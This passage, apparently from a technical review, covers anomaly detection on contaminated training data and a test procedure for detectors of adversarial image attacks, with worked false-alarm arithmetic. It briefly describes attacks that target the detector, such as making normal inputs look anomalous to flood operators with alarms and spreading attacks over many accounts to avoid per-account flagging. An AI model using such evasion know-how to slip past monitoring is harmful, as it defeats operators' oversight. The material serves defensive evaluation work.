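- Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, train a network for only ten rounds to reproduce its inputs, and discard the points whose reproductions fluctuate unusually from round to round. They report an average gain of 11.2% in F1, a measure that combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are real.
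- *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) adds a few labelled anomalies and some artificial ones.
- *IMPACT* (2026) uses influence functions to find contaminating samples in time series and relabel them as anomalies. Without this correction, detectors passed new anomalies as normal if they resembled the contaminating ones.

*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* leaves the contaminated detector unchanged and adds a second source of evidence at test time. The combined normality score is $s(x) + T(x)/\beta$, where $s$ comes from the contaminated detector, $T$ comes from the new evidence, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, adding evidence from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, raised one detector's AUROC from 0.655 to 0.974. CLIP alone reached 0.986, so including the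 contaminated detector did not help there. On a dataset of industrial defects where CLIP was weak, the adjustment lowered another detector's AUROC from 0.891 to 0.694. This kind of evidence also seems ill suited to small perturbations, because a slightly altered image of a beagle still looks like a beagle.

Most of these methods rely on anomalies being rare. Researchers usually test contamination levels of up to 20%, and the median share of anomalies in one collection of 57 datasets was 5%. Masakuna and colleagues say their method is not effective on highly contaminated data. If half of the data are perturbed, these methods have little basis for distinguishing the normal half.

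Cleaning can also make the threshold too low. Masakuna and colleagues report that their method keeps at least 90% of normal points but discards some even when the data contain no anomalies. If it discards the tenth of normal points that the detector would score highest, a threshold that flags 1% of the remaining points will flag 10.9% of all normal inputs. Designers can fit the score on cleaned data, but they should set the threshold on a separate, verified sample, without removing unusual inputs from it. With the conformal rule, a 1% false-positive rate requires at least 99 verified inputs, and even with 1,000 the actual rate will vary by about 0.3 percentage points from one sample to another.

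### A test procedure

For every image, the tester records the original it came from, the attack and its size limit, the weights the attack targeted, and whether the model's answer was wrong. An original and its altered copies should go into the same data split. Otherwise, the detector may recognise the picture instead of the alteration.

The detection threshold should be set on data that were not used to compute the covariance matrix, because the matrix fits those points closely and makes them look closer to the centre than new ones. For 2,560 normally distributed points with 512 features, the squared distance averages 512 for the fitted points and 641 for new ones. A threshold that flags 1% of the fitted points would flag about 92% of new clean inputs. Tuning layer weights or choosing between layers requires another separate part of the data, and the test images should not be used for any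 of these steps.

**Testers should measure false positives on clean inputs and on harmless distortions.** Useful distortions include blur, pixelation, changes in brightness, and random noise of the same size as the attack. Whether a distortion is harmless depends on the model. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, a change in brightness lowered accuracy by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. Testers should therefore report false positives separately for distorted images that the model still gets right.

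The tester should measure detection separately for attacks that the model trained on and attacks that it didn't, and divide each group into attempts that fooled the model and attempts that failed. If the designer tuned the detector on an attack that the model didn't train on, those results belong in a separate column. The tester should also state what the attacker knows. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) mainly assumes an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector, and also tests one who knows both.

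An attacker who knows the detector can target it as well as the classifier. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish attacks that disguise OOD inputs as normal from attacks that make normal inputs look OOD. The second kind could flood an operator with false alarms, and a test that includes only the first kind would miss this weakness.

Each candidate reference should go through the same test, with the same test images and target false-positive rate, so that only the reference changes. The table gives the alarm rates a good detector should have for each question.

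| Test inputs | Trained for this? (training distribution) | Tampering? (clean inputs) | Checked reasoning? (trusted set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, like those in use | low | low | low |
| Harmless distortions | low if used in training | low | low if handled in the usual way |
| Familiar attacks that failed | low | high | low if handled in the usual way |
| Familiar attacks that succeeded | low | high | high |
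| New attacks that failed | high | high | low if handled in the usual way |
| New attacks that succeeded | high | high | high |

Familiar attacks that fool the model are the most revealing group. A detector can be correct on the first question without flagging them, but an operator who takes the lack of a flag as a sign of safety would accept the model's errors.

### The cost of each reference

Suppose 1,000 attacks of a familiar kind reach the network that Mądry and colleagues trained, which classified 45.8% of perturbed images correctly. At that rate, it gets 458 right and 542 wrong. A detector that uses a clean reference set and flags 90% of each group raises about 412 alarms on correct answers and 488 on wrong ones. If the system refuses to answer after every alarm, it discards most of the correct answers that adversarial training made possible.

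If half the reference set is perturbed and the threshold flags 1% of the set, the detector can be expected to flag at most 20 of the 1,000 attacks. Even if all 20 had caused wrong answers, 522 errors would go unflagged. An operator has to choose between many unnecessary refusals and many missed errors. The refusals are usually easier to fix, because the operator can log an alarm or send the image to a person instead of refusing to answer.

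Whichever reference set the operator chooses, someone has to check the alarms. If a system receives one million inputs, including 100 attacks, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms and detect about 90 attacks.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Not attacks | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |

There are about 10,000 false alarms to 90 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all takes 168 hours. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only ten true alarms. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.009%. A test set of 10,000 clean images, the size of CIFAR-10's, is too small to verify such a rate. Even if the detector flagged none of those images, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 300 false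 alarms per million inputs.

A slower second detector, such as Lyons Keenan and colleagues' influence method, can reduce the number of alarms that people have to check. At 12 seconds per prompt, checking a million prompts would take 139 days of computing, but checking only the 10,089 that the first detector flagged would take 34 hours. The second detector can't catch the ten attacks that the first one missed, and it helps little if both flag the same harmless inputs.

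Operators can also count alarms by sender. Suppose the million inputs come from 10,000 accounts with 100 inputs each, and one account sends all the attacks. That account triggers about 90 alarms, and an ordinary account triggers one on average. If false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one ordinary account reaches ten alarms is below one in a thousand. False alarms often won't be independent, since a user with a scratched lens may trigger one with every photograph. An attacker can also spread the attacks over 100 accounts to make each account's count less unusual.
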